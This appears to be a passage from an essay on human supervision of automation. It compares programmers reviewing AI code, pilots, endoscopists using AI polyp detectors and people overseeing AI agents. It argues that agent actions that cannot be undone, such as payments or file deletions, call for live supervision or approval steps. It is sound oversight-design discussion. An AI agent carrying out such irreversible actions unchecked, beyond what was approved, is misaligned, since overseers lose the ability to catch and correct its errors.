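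A programmer reviewing an AI system's code can test a suspicion by running the code on an unusual input and comparing the result with what she expected. Someone controlling a system by hand can likewise test it by moving the stick, but someone only watching can't. The programmer can also ask a colleague to check the code again the next day, whereas a captain can't replay the last minute of a flight with a different crew.

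But these advantages help only people who use them. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could have kept testing, yet they handed over most of the silent defects. The faulty system looked like a working one, as did the 1968 autopilot that stopped without a warning, so more time would not have helped people who saw no reason to keep looking.

Colonoscopy combines monitoring with active control. The endoscopist watches a live picture while withdrawing the camera, so she has to notice a growth as it passes, much as a pilot has to notice a change on her instruments. The AI tool points out possible growths, but she still moves the camera and looks for growths herself. Studies of these tools therefore can't show how well a passive monitor would do.

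Agents that act over many steps raise the same problem as cockpit automation, because some of their actions can't be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it runs, because reviewing its output does not reliably catch its errors. This conclusion holds for an agent that sends payments or deletes files, since the money or data may be gone by the time anybody reviews the result. When an agent writes a report, a person can still prevent harm from an error by reading the report before anyone acts on it.

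Designers can often choose which of these situations the supervisor faces. An agent that prepares a payment and waits for approval lets her inspect it at her own pace, whereas one that pays immediately requires her to notice a mistake as it happens. This choice is unavailable for most of a flight, because the aircraft has to keep moving while the pilots think.
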